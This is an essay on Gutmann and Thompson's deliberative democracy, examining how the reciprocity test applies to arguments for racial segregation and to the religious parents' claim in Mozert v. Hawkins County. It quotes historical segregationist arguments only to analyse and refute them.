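# Reciprocity and provisionality: which moral claims may justify binding decisions

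## What Gutmann and Thompson ask of a moral claim

Deliberative democracy is a conception of democracy in which citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they make. Its roots go back to Athens, but the idea revived in the late twentieth century, largely through the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson developed one of its most detailed versions. Gutmann taught at Princeton and later became president of the University of Pennsylvania. Thompson, who died in 2025, spent most of his career at Harvard, where he founded the ethics centre.

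In their article *Moral Conflict and Political Consensus* (1990), Gutmann and Thompson asked which moral disputes belong on the political agenda and how opponents in those disputes should treat one another. Their book *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) sets out their full theory of deliberative democracy and applies it to abortion, affirmative action, health care and welfare. *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004) reprints the 1990 article and answers critics. Its opening chapter, *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, is the best short statement of their position. It defines deliberative democracy as a form of government in which free and equal citizens justify decisions to one another with mutually acceptable and generally accessible reasons. The conclusions they reach are "binding in the present on all citizens but open to challenge in the future".

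A claim here is a demand for a binding decision together with the reason someone gives for it. Gutmann and Thompson write mostly about the reason.

### Deciding while people still disagree

A legislature has to decide whether abortion is legal without waiting for everyone to agree. Gutmann and Thompson trace moral disagreement in politics to four sources: scarce resources, limited generosity, incompatible moral values and incomplete understanding. They think some of it would survive better information and better behaviour. Even fully altruistic people in a society of abundance would face the conflict between life and liberty that makes abortion hard. Some disagreement is therefore reasonable, and a government must still make decisions that bind the people who reasonably disagree.

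The familiar theories of justice do not help much here. Utilitarians want to maximise general welfare, and libertarians want to protect individuals from interference. Liberal egalitarians want a distribution that does not depend on natural endowments, and communitarians start from the way of life a community shares. Gutmann and Thompson call these first-order theories, because a defender of any one of them resolves moral conflict by showing that the competing principles are wrong. In *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, Gutmann and Thompson (2002) describe the problem this creates when the public is divided. A first-order theorist can impose the theory, which is not democratic, or submit it to the public's choice. But once citizens can accept or reject the theory, it becomes one of the options they are choosing between and no longer serves as the standard that settles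 their conflicts.

A second-order theory is about how to handle conflict among first-order theories, such as utilitarianism and libertarianism, so a citizen can hold one without giving up his own first-order theory. Whether majority rule qualifies depends on why he values it. It looks like the obvious candidate, since a majority can enact a utilitarian law one year and a libertarian one the next. But if he thinks majority approval makes a law just, he has replaced utility or liberty with another first-order principle. If he values majority rule only as a means to stability or legitimacy, he isn't adding a rival first-order theory, but then the theory gives him no grounds for criticising an unjust majority.

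Gutmann and Thompson want a second-order theory that contains substantive moral principles. To reconcile these two features, they hold the principles provisionally. The principles govern deliberation but can be revised through it, so a citizen can contest them without rejecting the theory.

### Counting preferences and asking for reasons

The main competitors at the second-order level are aggregative conceptions of democracy, which combine people's existing preferences without requiring anyone to justify them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* distinguishes two methods. In the first, people vote, usually for representatives, in an electoral contest modelled on the market, with parties competing like producers and voters choosing like consumers. In the second, officials take note of what people want and put it through an analytic filter such as cost-benefit analysis, perhaps correcting preferences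 that rest on misinformation. In both cases, the method itself justifies the outcome, and reasons matter only so far as they help an analyst predict or correct preferences.

Gutmann and Thompson concede that this approach yields a definite decision, at least in principle, that its procedures are relatively uncontroversial, and that it is less paternalistic than a theory that passes moral judgement on what people want. Their first main complaint is that taking existing preferences as the baseline leaves unexamined the distribution of power that helped to form them. Their second is that people have no way to challenge the method of aggregation, because an argument against cost-benefit analysis is not a preference that the analysis can include. This second complaint seems stronger against cost-benefit analysis than against voting, since an electorate can vote to change its voting rules. But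 that vote would still show only how many people wanted the change, not whether they had good grounds.

Voting and bargaining can still be legitimate on this view. Gutmann (2001), in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann*, expressly keeps both, and presents deliberation as a source of standards for criticizing preferences and a way of changing them. The theory could hardly do without voting and bargaining, because it has no procedure of its own for ending an argument when people don't reach consensus.

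### Six principles

Reciprocity, publicity and accountability govern how citizens deliberate. Basic liberty, basic opportunity and fair opportunity govern what they may decide.

Reciprocity is the principle that citizens owe one another reasons for binding laws which people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. The 2002 article refers to principles that such people can reasonably accept, while the 2004 chapter refers to principles that they cannot reasonably reject. The later wording seems harder to meet, since a person might be able to accept a reason and also have fair grounds for rejecting it. On either wording, a claim passes the reciprocity test if the reason offered for it meets this principle. That depends on whether people who want to find fair terms could accept the reason, not on how many people support the policy. Gutmann and Thompson note that public assistance for young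 mothers might be the best policy even if most Americans opposed it.

Reciprocity has a moral and an empirical side, according to *Democracy and Disagreement: The Sense of Reciprocity* (2010), a reader's blog summary of the 1996 book's second chapter. On the moral side, citizens appeal to principles that others with the same motive can share. An argument for national health care that appeals to basic opportunity for all would qualify. On the empirical side, their factual claims should agree with relatively reliable methods of inquiry, or at least be plausible. Reciprocity also requires that the people addressed be able to understand and assess the essential content of the reasons they are given.

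Publicity is the principle that citizens and officials should give their reasons for a binding decision in public, where others can answer them. Gutmann and Thompson contrast this with Rousseau's picture, in which each citizen reflects alone on the good of the whole society and then comes to the assembly to vote.

Accountability is the principle that those who decide for others answer to everyone the decision binds. Gutmann and Thompson call those bound by an official's decisions the official's moral constituents, a group larger than the electorate. If a country exports toxic waste, the foreigners who have to live with it are moral constituents of the officials who allowed the export, although they can't vote in that country.

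The three principles of content follow, on Gutmann and Thompson's account, from reciprocity:

- Basic liberty protects each person's integrity, through freedom of speech, religion and conscience, due process and equal protection under the law.
- Basic opportunity secures what people need in order to choose among good lives, which typically includes adequate health care, education, security, work and income.
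- Fair opportunity forbids discrimination in distributing goods that people value highly but may not need for a good life, such as public office.

An example from the same article illustrates the case for including them. Suppose that, after open debate, a majority acts through fully accountable officials to pass a law requiring everyone to worship as the majority does. A pure proceduralist has no grounds to object. But nobody could justify the law to the members of the minority, whose integrity it violates, so it fails on grounds of basic liberty however good the debate was.

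Critics reply that freedom of religion, however important, has no place in a theory of democracy, and that theorists who include it take decisions away from citizens. Gutmann and Thompson answer that people also dispute the meaning of publicity and accountability, so if being contestable disqualified a principle, it would disqualify these procedural principles too. This seems right, but it shows only that procedures have no special standing. The positive case for each liberty or opportunity must still rest on reciprocity, by showing that nobody could justify the denial to the person who loses it.

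The theory includes rights, but they too remain open to argument. People can challenge which values should count as fundamental and how to interpret them. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 1*, Thompson and Gutmann disagree on this point with constitutionalists, who hope to avoid moral disagreement by leaving fundamental values to an institution like the Supreme Court.

### Prudence and impartiality

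Prudence and impartiality are alternatives to reciprocity as standards for regulating political argument. Prudence requires only that a policy benefit all the parties, while impartiality requires that it be morally correct from an impersonal standpoint. The contrasts below follow the summary of *Democracy and Disagreement*.

| | Prudence | Reciprocity | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a justification must show | The policy is to everyone's advantage | People seeking fair terms could accept the reason | The reason holds for anyone in a similar position |
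| Motive | Self-interest | The wish to justify oneself to others | Altruism |
| Method | Bargaining | Deliberation | Demonstrating that one moral view is correct |
| Aim | A workable truce | Deliberative agreement | One comprehensive moral view for all |

The principle requires a reason to be both moral and acceptable to everyone, and each competitor challenges one of these requirements. A defender of prudence may ask why it isn't enough that everyone can accept a reason, while a defender of impartiality may ask why a moral reason needs everyone's acceptance at all.

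Gutmann and Thompson object to prudence because bargainers have no reason to care how the others fare, and because people rarely bargain as equals. Someone who bargained from a weak position will not find the outcome fair merely because it left him slightly better off than no deal. They object to impartiality because its defenders treat disagreement as a failure of reasoning that a more impersonal view would correct. On a question like abortion, that leaves its defenders with poor choices. They can let the majority suppress the minority's view, or they can try to take the question off the agenda. The second option is not neutral, because a state that does not legislate against abortion permits it.

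Gutmann and Thompson still allow some bargaining. In the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, Senator Frank Lautenberg argued that the treaty would hurt the most vulnerable members of the economy, while Senator Bill Bradley argued that rejecting it would hurt vulnerable workers more. They shared a moral aim but disagreed about consequences that the available empirical methods could not settle. A negotiated deal was better than leaving the matter open. Bargaining is also permissible when other people refuse to deliberate, or when deliberating would put a group at a further disadvantage. A candidate need not turn down money from political action committees while opponents keep taking it. But the candidate may not lie just because an opponent does, and where conditions make deliberation unfair, reciprocity calls for changing the institutions.

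### The comparison with replication

Gutmann and Thompson write that reciprocity is to justice in political ethics what replication is to truth in science. Scientists who report a discovery have to show their work publicly so that others can repeat it. Likewise, someone who proposes a principle of justice has to present it to the people it would bind and test it against their reasons.

The analogy also implies that citizens need not keep deliberating about a precept such as equal protection once the public has argued it through at length, just as nobody needs to keep replicating tests of the law of gravity. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* applies the same reasoning to slavery. A society need not reargue the question every generation, because the case against slavery met the challenge in the past and there is no reason to think it would fail today.

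Gutmann and Thompson hold that deliberation at some stage is necessary for establishing justice but not sufficient, so a law can be unjust even if people deliberated about it. Reciprocity governs how people work out what justice requires in a given case, and is not an axiom from which they could derive the right policy.

The comparison with scientific replication is imperfect. A careful replication that fails counts against the original finding, but a citizen's refusal to accept a reason counts against that reason only if the refusal is reasonable. Deciding whether it is reasonable takes further moral argument, because no measurement can settle the question.

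The analogy does help answer an objection from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. He argues that if he accepts the conclusions of *Democracy and Disagreement*, then two philosophers have reached sound conclusions without any actual political deliberation, and deliberation looks unnecessary. If he rejects their conclusions, he should also reject the deliberation they recommend. Gutmann and Thompson reply that their conclusions are normative hypotheses, which better arguments can refute or refine and which still have to go through real debate. This answers both halves of the dilemma fairly well, because a plausible hypothesis still needs testing, and someone who doubts it has, if anything, more reason to test it.

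### What the test constrains

The reciprocity test applies to the reasons people offer for binding others by law. It does not forbid anyone to hold a desire, however selfish or sectarian, or to speak. Gutmann and Thompson say that a supporter of abortion rights should not deny opponents the right to speak against abortion, even outside an abortion clinic. In the 2004 chapter they also defend the right to argue about marriage on religious grounds. Basic liberty, one of the theory's own principles, covers speech and conscience, so a deliberative democrat who silenced people for giving bad reasons would violate it.

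The test applies to the reason given for a law, so a group whose argument fails it can offer a better argument for the same law. The group may also win the vote with the argument that failed. The law then takes effect, but its opponents can say that its supporters have not justified it to the people who must obey it.

Much political activity is not directly subject to the test. Officials may bargain, or even order secret operations, as long as someone justifies the use of such methods at some point in a deliberative process. Gutmann and Thompson do not require endless public meetings or a moral reason for every decision.

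This division between speaking and binding does not answer one objection, which Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge as a recurring complaint. Some critics hold that deliberative democracy excludes people informally, through norms about what counts as proper argument, even where the law excludes no one. A legal right to speak is less useful to a person whose way of arguing makes everyone else stop listening.

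### Rawls's criterion, and two kinds of disagreement

Gutmann and Thompson's requirements closely resemble the political philosopher John Rawls's criterion of reciprocity. Under that criterion, citizens exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that their reasons justify what they support, and reasonably think that other free and equal citizens could reasonably accept those reasons. Gutmann and Thompson reject the common reading that Rawls simply puts rights ahead of democratic deliberation.

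Rawls, however, applies the demand for shared reasons chiefly to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, whereas Gutmann and Thompson apply theirs to citizens' claims about all goods. Rawls also lets citizens meet the demand by thinking honestly about what others could accept. Gutmann and Thompson don't consider this enough, and require actual deliberation about the reasoning behind a law at some point.

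Reidy (2007), in *Reciprocity and Reasonable Disagreement*, argues that, given how deep reasonable disagreement goes, Rawls's principle of legitimacy is "either wildly utopian or simply toothless", depending on how one interprets the reciprocity in it. He proposes that citizens owe one another reciprocity of interests but not reciprocity in judgement. One could raise the same objection to Gutmann and Thompson. Their standard would permit few laws if it required reasons on which all reasonable people converge, and would rule out few if it required only reasons that others can respect.

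Gutmann and Thompson do not expect the reciprocity test to settle every moral dispute in one side's favor. They call a moral conflict a deliberative disagreement when nobody can reasonably reject either side's position from a reciprocal point of view. Abortion is their standard example. If people can reasonably reject one side's position from that point of view, as with racial segregation, the disagreement is nondeliberative.

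In a deliberative disagreement, the government may act on either position, and citizens owe one another restraint in how they reject the opposing view. Gutmann and Thompson call this restraint an economy of moral disagreement. This answers the charge of utopianism, since a law can be legitimate without agreement. The charge of toothlessness is harder to answer. Gutmann and Thompson must show that the test can exclude a position some citizens sincerely hold, on grounds other than that most people now find it repugnant.

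## Racial segregation: a claim that fails the test

In 1890 Louisiana required railways to carry Black and white passengers in separate cars, and in 1896 the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. Few white Americans of the time found the law repugnant. Segregation is therefore a fair case for checking the reciprocity test, because the law would have passed a test that only measured prevailing opinion.

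Gutmann and Thompson use segregation as their standard example of a nondeliberative disagreement. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* puts calls to exclude Black people, Jews or homosexuals from various associations in the same class, and contrasts them with disputes like the one over abortion. Slavery also belongs in this class, although they consider it a settled question.

### The principles of preclusion

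Gutmann and Thompson's 1990 article presents two sets of principles. Principles of preclusion determine which matters a legislature may properly take up, and principles of accommodation govern how citizens should treat opponents on the matters that remain. To get past preclusion, a position must at least be a moral one, which requires meeting three conditions, here called the standpoint, evidence and plausibility conditions. Gutmann and Thompson's later accounts restate most of this content as part of reciprocity.

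| Condition | 1990 article | *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) | *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | The argument presupposes a disinterested view that any member of society could take, whatever his or her race, sex or class | Citizens appeal to principles that others with the same motive can share | The principles are ones that people seeking fair terms cannot reasonably reject |
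| Evidence | Premises that depend on fact or logic are open in principle to challenge by accepted methods of inquiry | Factual claims agree with relatively reliable methods of inquiry | Citizens can understand the basis of the reasons, including those that come from experts |
| Plausibility | Other premises are not radically implausible | Claims that those methods cannot settle are at least plausible | The people addressed can understand the essential content, so an appeal to revelation alone is not enough |

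The rows match only loosely. The 1990 conditions are also weaker than they look, because none of them requires a premise to be true. The evidence condition requires only that other people be able to test the premise, and the plausibility condition excludes only premises that are "radically" implausible. Such weak requirements suit the conditions' purpose, which is to keep a few positions off the agenda while admitting nearly everything that legislatures ordinarily argue about.

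The 1996 wording is stricter about facts, since a claim must now agree with reliable inquiry and not merely be open to it. The 2004 wording is stricter about principles, because people can have good grounds to reject a reason even when it comes from a standpoint anyone could adopt.

### Racial inferiority

Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, said in 1861 that the new government rested on the natural inequality of the races. He presented this as a recent scientific discovery and compared its slow acceptance to that of Galileo's ideas. Defenders of segregation later relied on the same premise of natural inequality.

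If someone offers the premise as science, it satisfies the 1990 evidence condition because other people can test it, even though it is false. It violates the condition only when someone lets nothing count against it and treats every accomplished Black person as an exception. Under the 1996 wording, the premise fails in both cases.

However, a test that depended on facts alone would have been least useful when people most needed it. In 1896 a good deal of respectable science endorsed a hierarchy of races, so a citizen who honestly applied the evidence condition, with the methods his contemporaries accepted, might not have been able to refute the premise.

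The standpoint condition does not have this weakness. In a private note usually dated to 1854, Abraham Lincoln considered the reasons one man might give for enslaving another. If the reason is colour, he wrote, the slaveholder must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin, and if it is intellect, to the first man he meets with a better mind. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, had similarly observed in an 1809 letter that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord over other people. Both arguments show that the slaveholder needs a second premise, that superior people may rule inferior ones, and that he would not accept this premise if somebody else applied it to him. Neither argument depends on the races being equal in ability.

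Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter in *Plessy*, illustrates the same gap. The Heritage Foundation's *The Case for Color-Blindness* calls his dissent the most famous in the Court's history, for its statement that "our constitution is color-blind". In the same opinion, Harlan described the white race as dominant in prestige, education and wealth, and expected it to remain so, but he still voted to strike down the law. His dissent shows that a person in 1896 could share much of his contemporaries' outlook on race and still see that it did not justify separate railway cars.

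A defender of slavery could escape Lincoln's argument by being consistent. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, argued in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that free competition ruins the weak and that they do better under a master, and he did not confine the argument to Black people. Because Fitzhugh's principle is general, it is hard to say that it violates the standpoint condition. His claim that slaves fared better than wage labourers can be tested against evidence, and it fails, but a determined follower could still hold the principle that some people exist to be ruled. Of the 1990 conditions, only plausibility could then exclude that principle. On the later version, the slave can reasonably reject it because it gives no weight to his judgement about his own life. This is a better answer, but it assumes that he is a free and equal person, which Fitzhugh denied.

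### Divine command

The trial judge in the case that became *Loving v. Virginia*, which ended bans on interracial marriage in 1967, wrote that God had placed the races on separate continents and therefore did not intend them to mix. One of the two arguments here is an inference from geography, which anyone can check. By the same reasoning, Europeans should not live in Virginia, so the inference fails the evidence condition on logic alone.

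The other is a premise about what God intends. A citizen who does not share the judge's faith cannot assess it, so it is not an accessible reason. Arguments from religious authority generally have this problem, whether or not they concern race. The objection is only that the judge sent a couple out of the state on grounds they could not examine, whether or not he was sincere or right about God.

Many abolitionists also believed that God was on their side, but their demand did not depend on that belief, because a person of any religion or none can understand the wrong done to a slave. Setting aside the geography, the judge had no comparable argument that didn't depend on religious belief.

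### Social peace

The majority in *Plessy* held that a legislature may consider established customs and act to preserve public peace and good order. Louisville gave the same kind of reason for barring Black families from moving onto mostly white blocks and white families from moving onto mostly Black ones. The Supreme Court struck down that ordinance in *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917). It accepted that preventing racial conflict was a worthy aim but held that the city could not pursue it by denying people their rights.

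This argument is the hardest to exclude under the 1990 conditions. Everybody has an interest in not living amid riots, so the aim of preventing them passes the standpoint condition. Whether separation reduces violence is a factual question that people can investigate, and wanting peace is not implausible.

The argument relies on a premise that its defenders usually left unstated. Where the violence came from white people who objected to Black neighbours, the ordinance took their hostility as fixed and required Black families to adjust to it. A white resident would hardly accept the general rule that whoever threatens violence gets the law he wants, since someone could use it against him. The argument therefore fails the standpoint condition if the premise is made explicit, and without the premise it doesn't explain why the city should restrict the people under threat rather than police those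 threatening them.

Unlike a permanent rule segregating railway cars, a temporary separation to keep the peace may be justifiable to everyone it affects. California used to assign new prisoners to shared cells by race for up to 60 days, arguing that racial gangs would otherwise attack cellmates. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the Supreme Court required the state to meet the strictest standard of justification but did not prohibit the practice outright. The measure was temporary, it applied to every group, and the danger came from several sides. A prisoner of any race might accept the state's reason if the evidence were good, but he would have grounds to reject it if less drastic measures worked as well.

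### The wish not to mix

Some white citizens supported segregation without any theory to justify it. They did not want to sit, swim or study next to Black people, and they wanted a law to spare them from doing so. As it stands, this preference is not a reason for anyone else to accept such a law. Learning that white passengers would rather not sit near her gives a Black passenger no grounds to obey it.

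In 1959 the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler showed how to turn the wish into a principle. He opposed segregation, but he worried that the Court had not found a neutral ground for its decision against segregated schools. He argued that if segregation denies freedom of association to people who want to mix, integration forces association on people who find it repugnant. Freedom of association is plainly a moral reason that anyone can appeal to.

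Freedom of association does not support the laws that segregationists actually passed, because those laws also separated people who wanted to associate. In 1904, a Kentucky statute prohibited Berea College, a private college that had chosen to teach Black and white students together, from continuing to do so. Anyone who appealed to freedom of association would have had to oppose that statute. Whether the principle supports a private club's right to choose its members is a much harder question.

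### A bad reason and a reason that isn't a moral one

The arguments for segregation fail in different ways. The bare wish not to mix with other races is not a moral reason. Divine command may be a moral reason for believers, but they cannot use it alone to justify a law to people outside their faith. The claim of racial inferiority, when offered as a hypothesis, is a factual premise that turned out to be false. Social peace is a genuine moral reason, but segregationists draw the wrong conclusion from it.

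The 1990 conditions separate moral positions from nonmoral ones, while the later reciprocity test separates positions that people can reasonably reject from those they cannot. An argument from social peace with a hidden unfair premise can meet the 1990 conditions and still fail the reciprocity test. Some segregationists made moral arguments that people could reasonably reject, so it would be a mistake to equate nondeliberative disagreement with the absence of moral argument.

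A position can be morally wrong and still pass the reciprocity test. In a passage of *Democracy and Disagreement* that Hauptli (2022) reproduces in *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy”*, Gutmann and Thompson observe that citizens can think a position morally wrong but still worthy of moral respect, and they give a moderate pro-life view as an example. Another passage there describes the character this requires, which includes the ability to tell respectable differences of opinion from merely tolerable ones. A supporter of abortion rights may owe the moderate opponent respect for the position as well as for the person, but a Black citizen in 1896 owed the segregationist no such respect for his position, although the theory would still protect the segregationist's right to state it.

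Gutmann and Thompson presume that critics should answer a position on its merits rather than explain it away as a product of bad motives, poor judgement or upbringing. The presumption gives way when critics can show that the position is justifiable mainly from a perspective that depends on such conditions. Gutmann and Thompson write that mutual respect may then even require critics to point out the position's defective origins. Segregation seems to meet this standard, since the arguments for it changed repeatedly while the demand stayed the same. But critics have to show this by first answering the arguments, because otherwise anyone could avoid them by calling an opponent prejudiced.

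### Which preferences fail

A preference for a law fails when no admissible reason, meaning one that meets the principle of reciprocity, supports that law. The same preference can therefore fail when supported by one reason and pass when supported by another.

Jackson, Mississippi, used to run separate public swimming pools for Black and white residents. After a court held the city's segregated facilities unconstitutional, Jackson closed its pools rather than integrate them. A resident who supports the closure because white people do not want to swim with Black people gives Black residents no reason they could accept. Suppose instead that another city's pools need expensive repairs, and a resident wants to close them and spend the money on schools. His neighbours could accept that reason even if they think he undervalues swimming, and the council may act on it if he wins the vote.

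Jackson's officials argued that the city could not run integrated pools safely and economically, rather than appealing to distaste. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the closure by five votes to four. The officials' argument raises the problem of pretext, because anyone who knows the test can offer respectable reasons for a law they want on other grounds.

Gutmann and Thompson do not make everything depend on motive. In another context they write that whether advocates are partisan matters less than whether they act as if they recognise an obligation to justify themselves. We can often deal with pretext without knowing officials' motives, because the reason they offer still has to support the law. If a city could afford its pools for years while they were segregated, officials who say it cannot afford them in the year of integration should have to produce the accounts.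 If integration raises the costs because white swimmers stay away or threaten trouble, the argument from economy depends on the same hostility as the argument from social peace. Some pretexts will survive this questioning. The law then has an adequate public reason, and the complaint is about the officials who offered it rather than the law's justification.

Aggregative conceptions, by contrast, may discount a preference because counting it would lead to a worse total, but not because it lacks a justification. If a white passenger wants a separate car because he falsely believes that Black passengers carry disease, an analyst could correct his preference. If he simply dislikes their company, there is no error to correct, and his dislike goes into the total. Whether the total favors segregation then depends on how many people share the dislike and how strongly they feel it.

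The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed his own filter for this problem in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant's wish for a place at law school is personal, while his wish that Black applicants not receive places is external. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian calculation should leave out external preferences. This excludes the segregationist, but it also excludes the altruist who wants poor families to have medical care. The reciprocity test handles these two cases better because it admits the altruist, who can give a reason that others could accept, and excludes the segregationist, who cannot. However, it requires someone to judge the reasons, whereas Dworkin's filter requires only a judgement about what the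 preference is for.

### Whether the test was liberal from the start

That need for judgement gives critics their strongest objection. Stanley Fish, a literary scholar who also writes on law, argues in "Mutual Respect as a Device of Exclusion" (1999) that Gutmann and Thompson offer respect only to people who already accept their terms. He thinks nobody can stand outside politics to separate reasonable opponents from unreasonable ones. On this view, calling the segregationist's premises radically implausible just means that his side lost. Fish accepts that a liberal society excludes segregationists, since he thinks every society excludes somebody, but he wants liberals to admit that they do it to win and not to credit the result to reason.

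Robert George, a natural-law philosopher at Princeton, starts from nearly the opposite position. His *Law, Democracy, and Moral Disagreement* (1997) reviews *Democracy and Disagreement* together with a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. George believes that reason can settle moral questions, including some that Gutmann and Thompson leave open. He holds that the case against abortion rests on embryology and the equal worth of human beings, and doesn't depend on revelation. If he is right, that case meets all three of the 1990 conditions, and the comparison with slavery becomes a problem for Gutmann and Thompson. Defenders of slavery denied that some human beings had a full claim to protection, and George thinks defenders of abortion do the same. From his standpoint, Gutmann and Thompson treat the first denial as beyond reasonable argument and the second as reasonable because of moral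 premises they already held.

Gutmann and Thompson answered their critics in "Democratic Disagreement" (1999), the closing essay of the volume in which Fish's piece appeared. They treat their principles, like their conclusions in the reply to Schauer, as hypotheses that citizens may challenge and revise in actual debate, and they do not claim that the principles are neutral. They later said flatly that neither substantive nor procedural principles are morally neutral. In the 2004 chapter, they concede that the reasons people usually give for such principles are "associated with liberalism, broadly speaking". They add that the rival procedural theories rest on the same values, because anyone who prefers majority rule to minority rule must have a moral reason, and that reason will refer to free and equal persons.

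They state their premises openly, which answers the charge that they hid them, but a critic can still object that the premises decide the outcome. How much that matters depends on how much the test has to assume to reach a given verdict.

The test has to assume very little to reject segregation. Utilitarians count each person equally, libertarians hold that people own themselves, and liberal egalitarians give everyone the same standing in the distribution of goods. Each theory has its own grounds for rejecting a law that treats a race as unfit for company, though a utilitarian who counts every dislike, including racial ones, may have trouble reaching that result. Communitarians are a harder case, because a community's shared way of life can include a caste system. Conservatives do not reject the premise of equal standing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends colour-blindness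 as the goal of the most successful civil rights advocates for over a century. Libertarians, egalitarians and the Heritage Foundation share this assumption, so it is not liberal in a way that should trouble readers worried about partisan bias.

Many segregationists accepted the premise too, at least in public. The *Plessy* majority insisted that separate cars were consistent with Black citizens' legal equality, and that if Black people saw a badge of inferiority in the law, this was only their own interpretation. Applying the test to an opponent who reasons like this requires no moral premise beyond the equality he already professes. We can ask him whether he would accept the same arrangement if he were assigned to the other car. Fish underrates how much of the historical argument went on in these terms.

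He is right about the opponent who rejects the premise altogether. Fitzhugh and Stephens did not think they owed Black people reasons, and no argument that begins from fair terms among equals will move someone who denies that the others are equals. Such an opponent may challenge the principle of reciprocity, which is open to revision, but he has little chance of changing it in his favor because he would have to justify the change to everyone it binds, including the people he wants to subordinate. Gutmann and Thompson can reasonably reply that a man who refuses to justify himself to those he rules has given them no reason to obey and is relying on force. That seems a sufficient answer for the people he rules, even if it doesn't persuade him.

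George's objection is harder to answer in this way. He accepts that everyone with full moral standing deserves a justification, but he disputes who has that standing. Reciprocity alone does not determine whether a fetus is owed a justification. Gutmann and Thompson need a moral argument about the fetus to support their judgement that reasonable people can differ on this, and their openness to revising their principles does not supply one.

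## Religious parents and school readers: reasons others cannot assess

Robert George says his case against abortion does not need revelation. By contrast, the parents who sued the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, in 1983 based their objection to a set of schoolbooks on the Bible. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Gutmann and Thompson discuss the parents' claim as one that fails the reciprocity test. It is a harder example than segregation because the parents wanted their own children excused from reading lessons and did not want to rule anyone else.

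### The Holt readers

The dispute in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (Sixth Circuit, 1987) was over the Holt, Rinehart and Winston reading series, which the board had adopted for grades one to eight. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian and mother of four, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader and objected on religious grounds to any teaching about telepathy. She spent more than 200 hours on the series and sorted the passages that offended her into seventeen categories, including evolution, secular humanism, pacifism, magic and "futuristic supernaturalism", by which she meant teaching that man is God. She placed a line crediting Leonardo da Vinci with an almost divine creativity in that last category. Bob Mozert objected to biographies of women known for achievements outside the home. Frost found some passages objectionable on their own, but her main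 objection was to the series as a whole.

At first, the principal of Church Hill Middle School let objecting pupils leave during reading lessons and work from an older textbook series in the library or an office, and two elementary schools also excused pupils. In November 1983 the board voted unanimously to end these arrangements. The schools suspended several children who refused to read the Holt books, and most of the children ended up at home, in religious schools or in another county. Seven families sued. They asked the board to let their children use other books or stay out of the lessons, and did not ask it to withdraw the Holt books.

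Federal trial judge Thomas Hull ruled for the parents in 1986. He ordered the schools to excuse the children from reading lessons, left the parents to teach reading at home, and awarded $51,531 in damages. Remes (1986), in *Opting Out of Reading Class in Tennessee*, called the ruling a particularly regrettable example of courts adding to the confusion over the Constitution's religion clauses. The Sixth Circuit reversed Hull's decision in 1987.

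All three appeal judges voted for the board, though for different reasons. Chief Judge Pierce Lively wrote that the constitutional guarantee of free exercise of religion forbids the government from making people affirm or deny a belief, or do something their religion prohibits. He found that the Hawkins County schools had only exposed pupils to ideas. Nobody had shown that a teacher made a pupil profess belief in anything in the stories, and pupils were free to give a Biblical interpretation in class.

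The parents relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the Supreme Court allowed Amish families to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Lively replied that the Amish were preparing their children for life in a separate community, while the Tennessee parents wanted theirs to have all the skills of modern life. Tennessee also let parents send their children to church schools or teach them at home. Because Lively found no burden on religion, he did not decide whether the board had a good enough reason for refusing.

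### From reciprocity to the verdict

Gutmann and Thompson also side with the board, but by another route. Lively asked what the school had made the children do, whereas they ask what reason the parents could give to everyone else. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A public school's reading programme is a binding decision, and so is an order that the school excuse some pupils from it. Whoever demands either one owes the others a reason.
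2. People seeking fair terms must be able to accept the reason, which they cannot do unless they can assess it.
3. The parents' reason is that the Bible, as they read it, forbids their children to study these books.
4. Someone outside their faith could judge whether that is so only by first adopting their view of the Bible, and reciprocity does not oblige him to adopt it.
5. The board has a reason that other citizens can assess. Children who will one day govern alongside people unlike themselves need practice in understanding and judging unfamiliar views.
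6. The board may therefore refuse the exemption.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth step. Frost testified that the Bible was the totality of her beliefs, and that nobody could present themes such as evolution, feminism or magic in any way without offending them. A neighbour could not weigh her objection unless he shared her reading of the Bible. Belonging to the same religion would not have been enough, because other members of the parents' churches, and even their pastors, disagreed with them about the books.

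The parents also assumed that the schools were presenting fiction and make-believe as fact, but the court found nothing in the record to support this. Reciprocity requires factual claims to agree with reliable methods of inquiry, so this part of the complaint should fail even for someone who shares the parents' faith.

The board's reason in the fifth step fits Gutmann's theory of education. *What is it Like to be a Deliberative Democrat?* (Pamental, 1998) explains that Gutmann's *Democratic Education* commits a democratic society to educating every educable child to take part in shaping it. Her principle of nonrepression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use education to restrict rational argument about rival ideas of the good life. Parents who want a school to shield their children from such ideas are asking it to help restrict that argument. The principle also forbids school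 boards to use a reading series to suppress the parents' ideas.

### Revelation and parental liberty

The parents can argue that God forbids the books, or that parents should generally be free to direct their children's religious upbringing and a school should not override a sincere conviction without a strong reason. An atheist can assess the second argument. He may have convictions he would like the school to respect, and he can ask how far this freedom should extend when a child's interests differ from the parents'. He needs to know that the parents are sincere, but not that they are right. The board's lawyers conceded before the trial that the parents were sincere.

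In court the parents relied on the second reason. They appealed to the right of free exercise and did not ask the judges to agree with them about telepathy. The conclusion that their claim fails reciprocity is therefore correct about their reason for rejecting the books, but it does not show that their reason for wanting an exemption fails.

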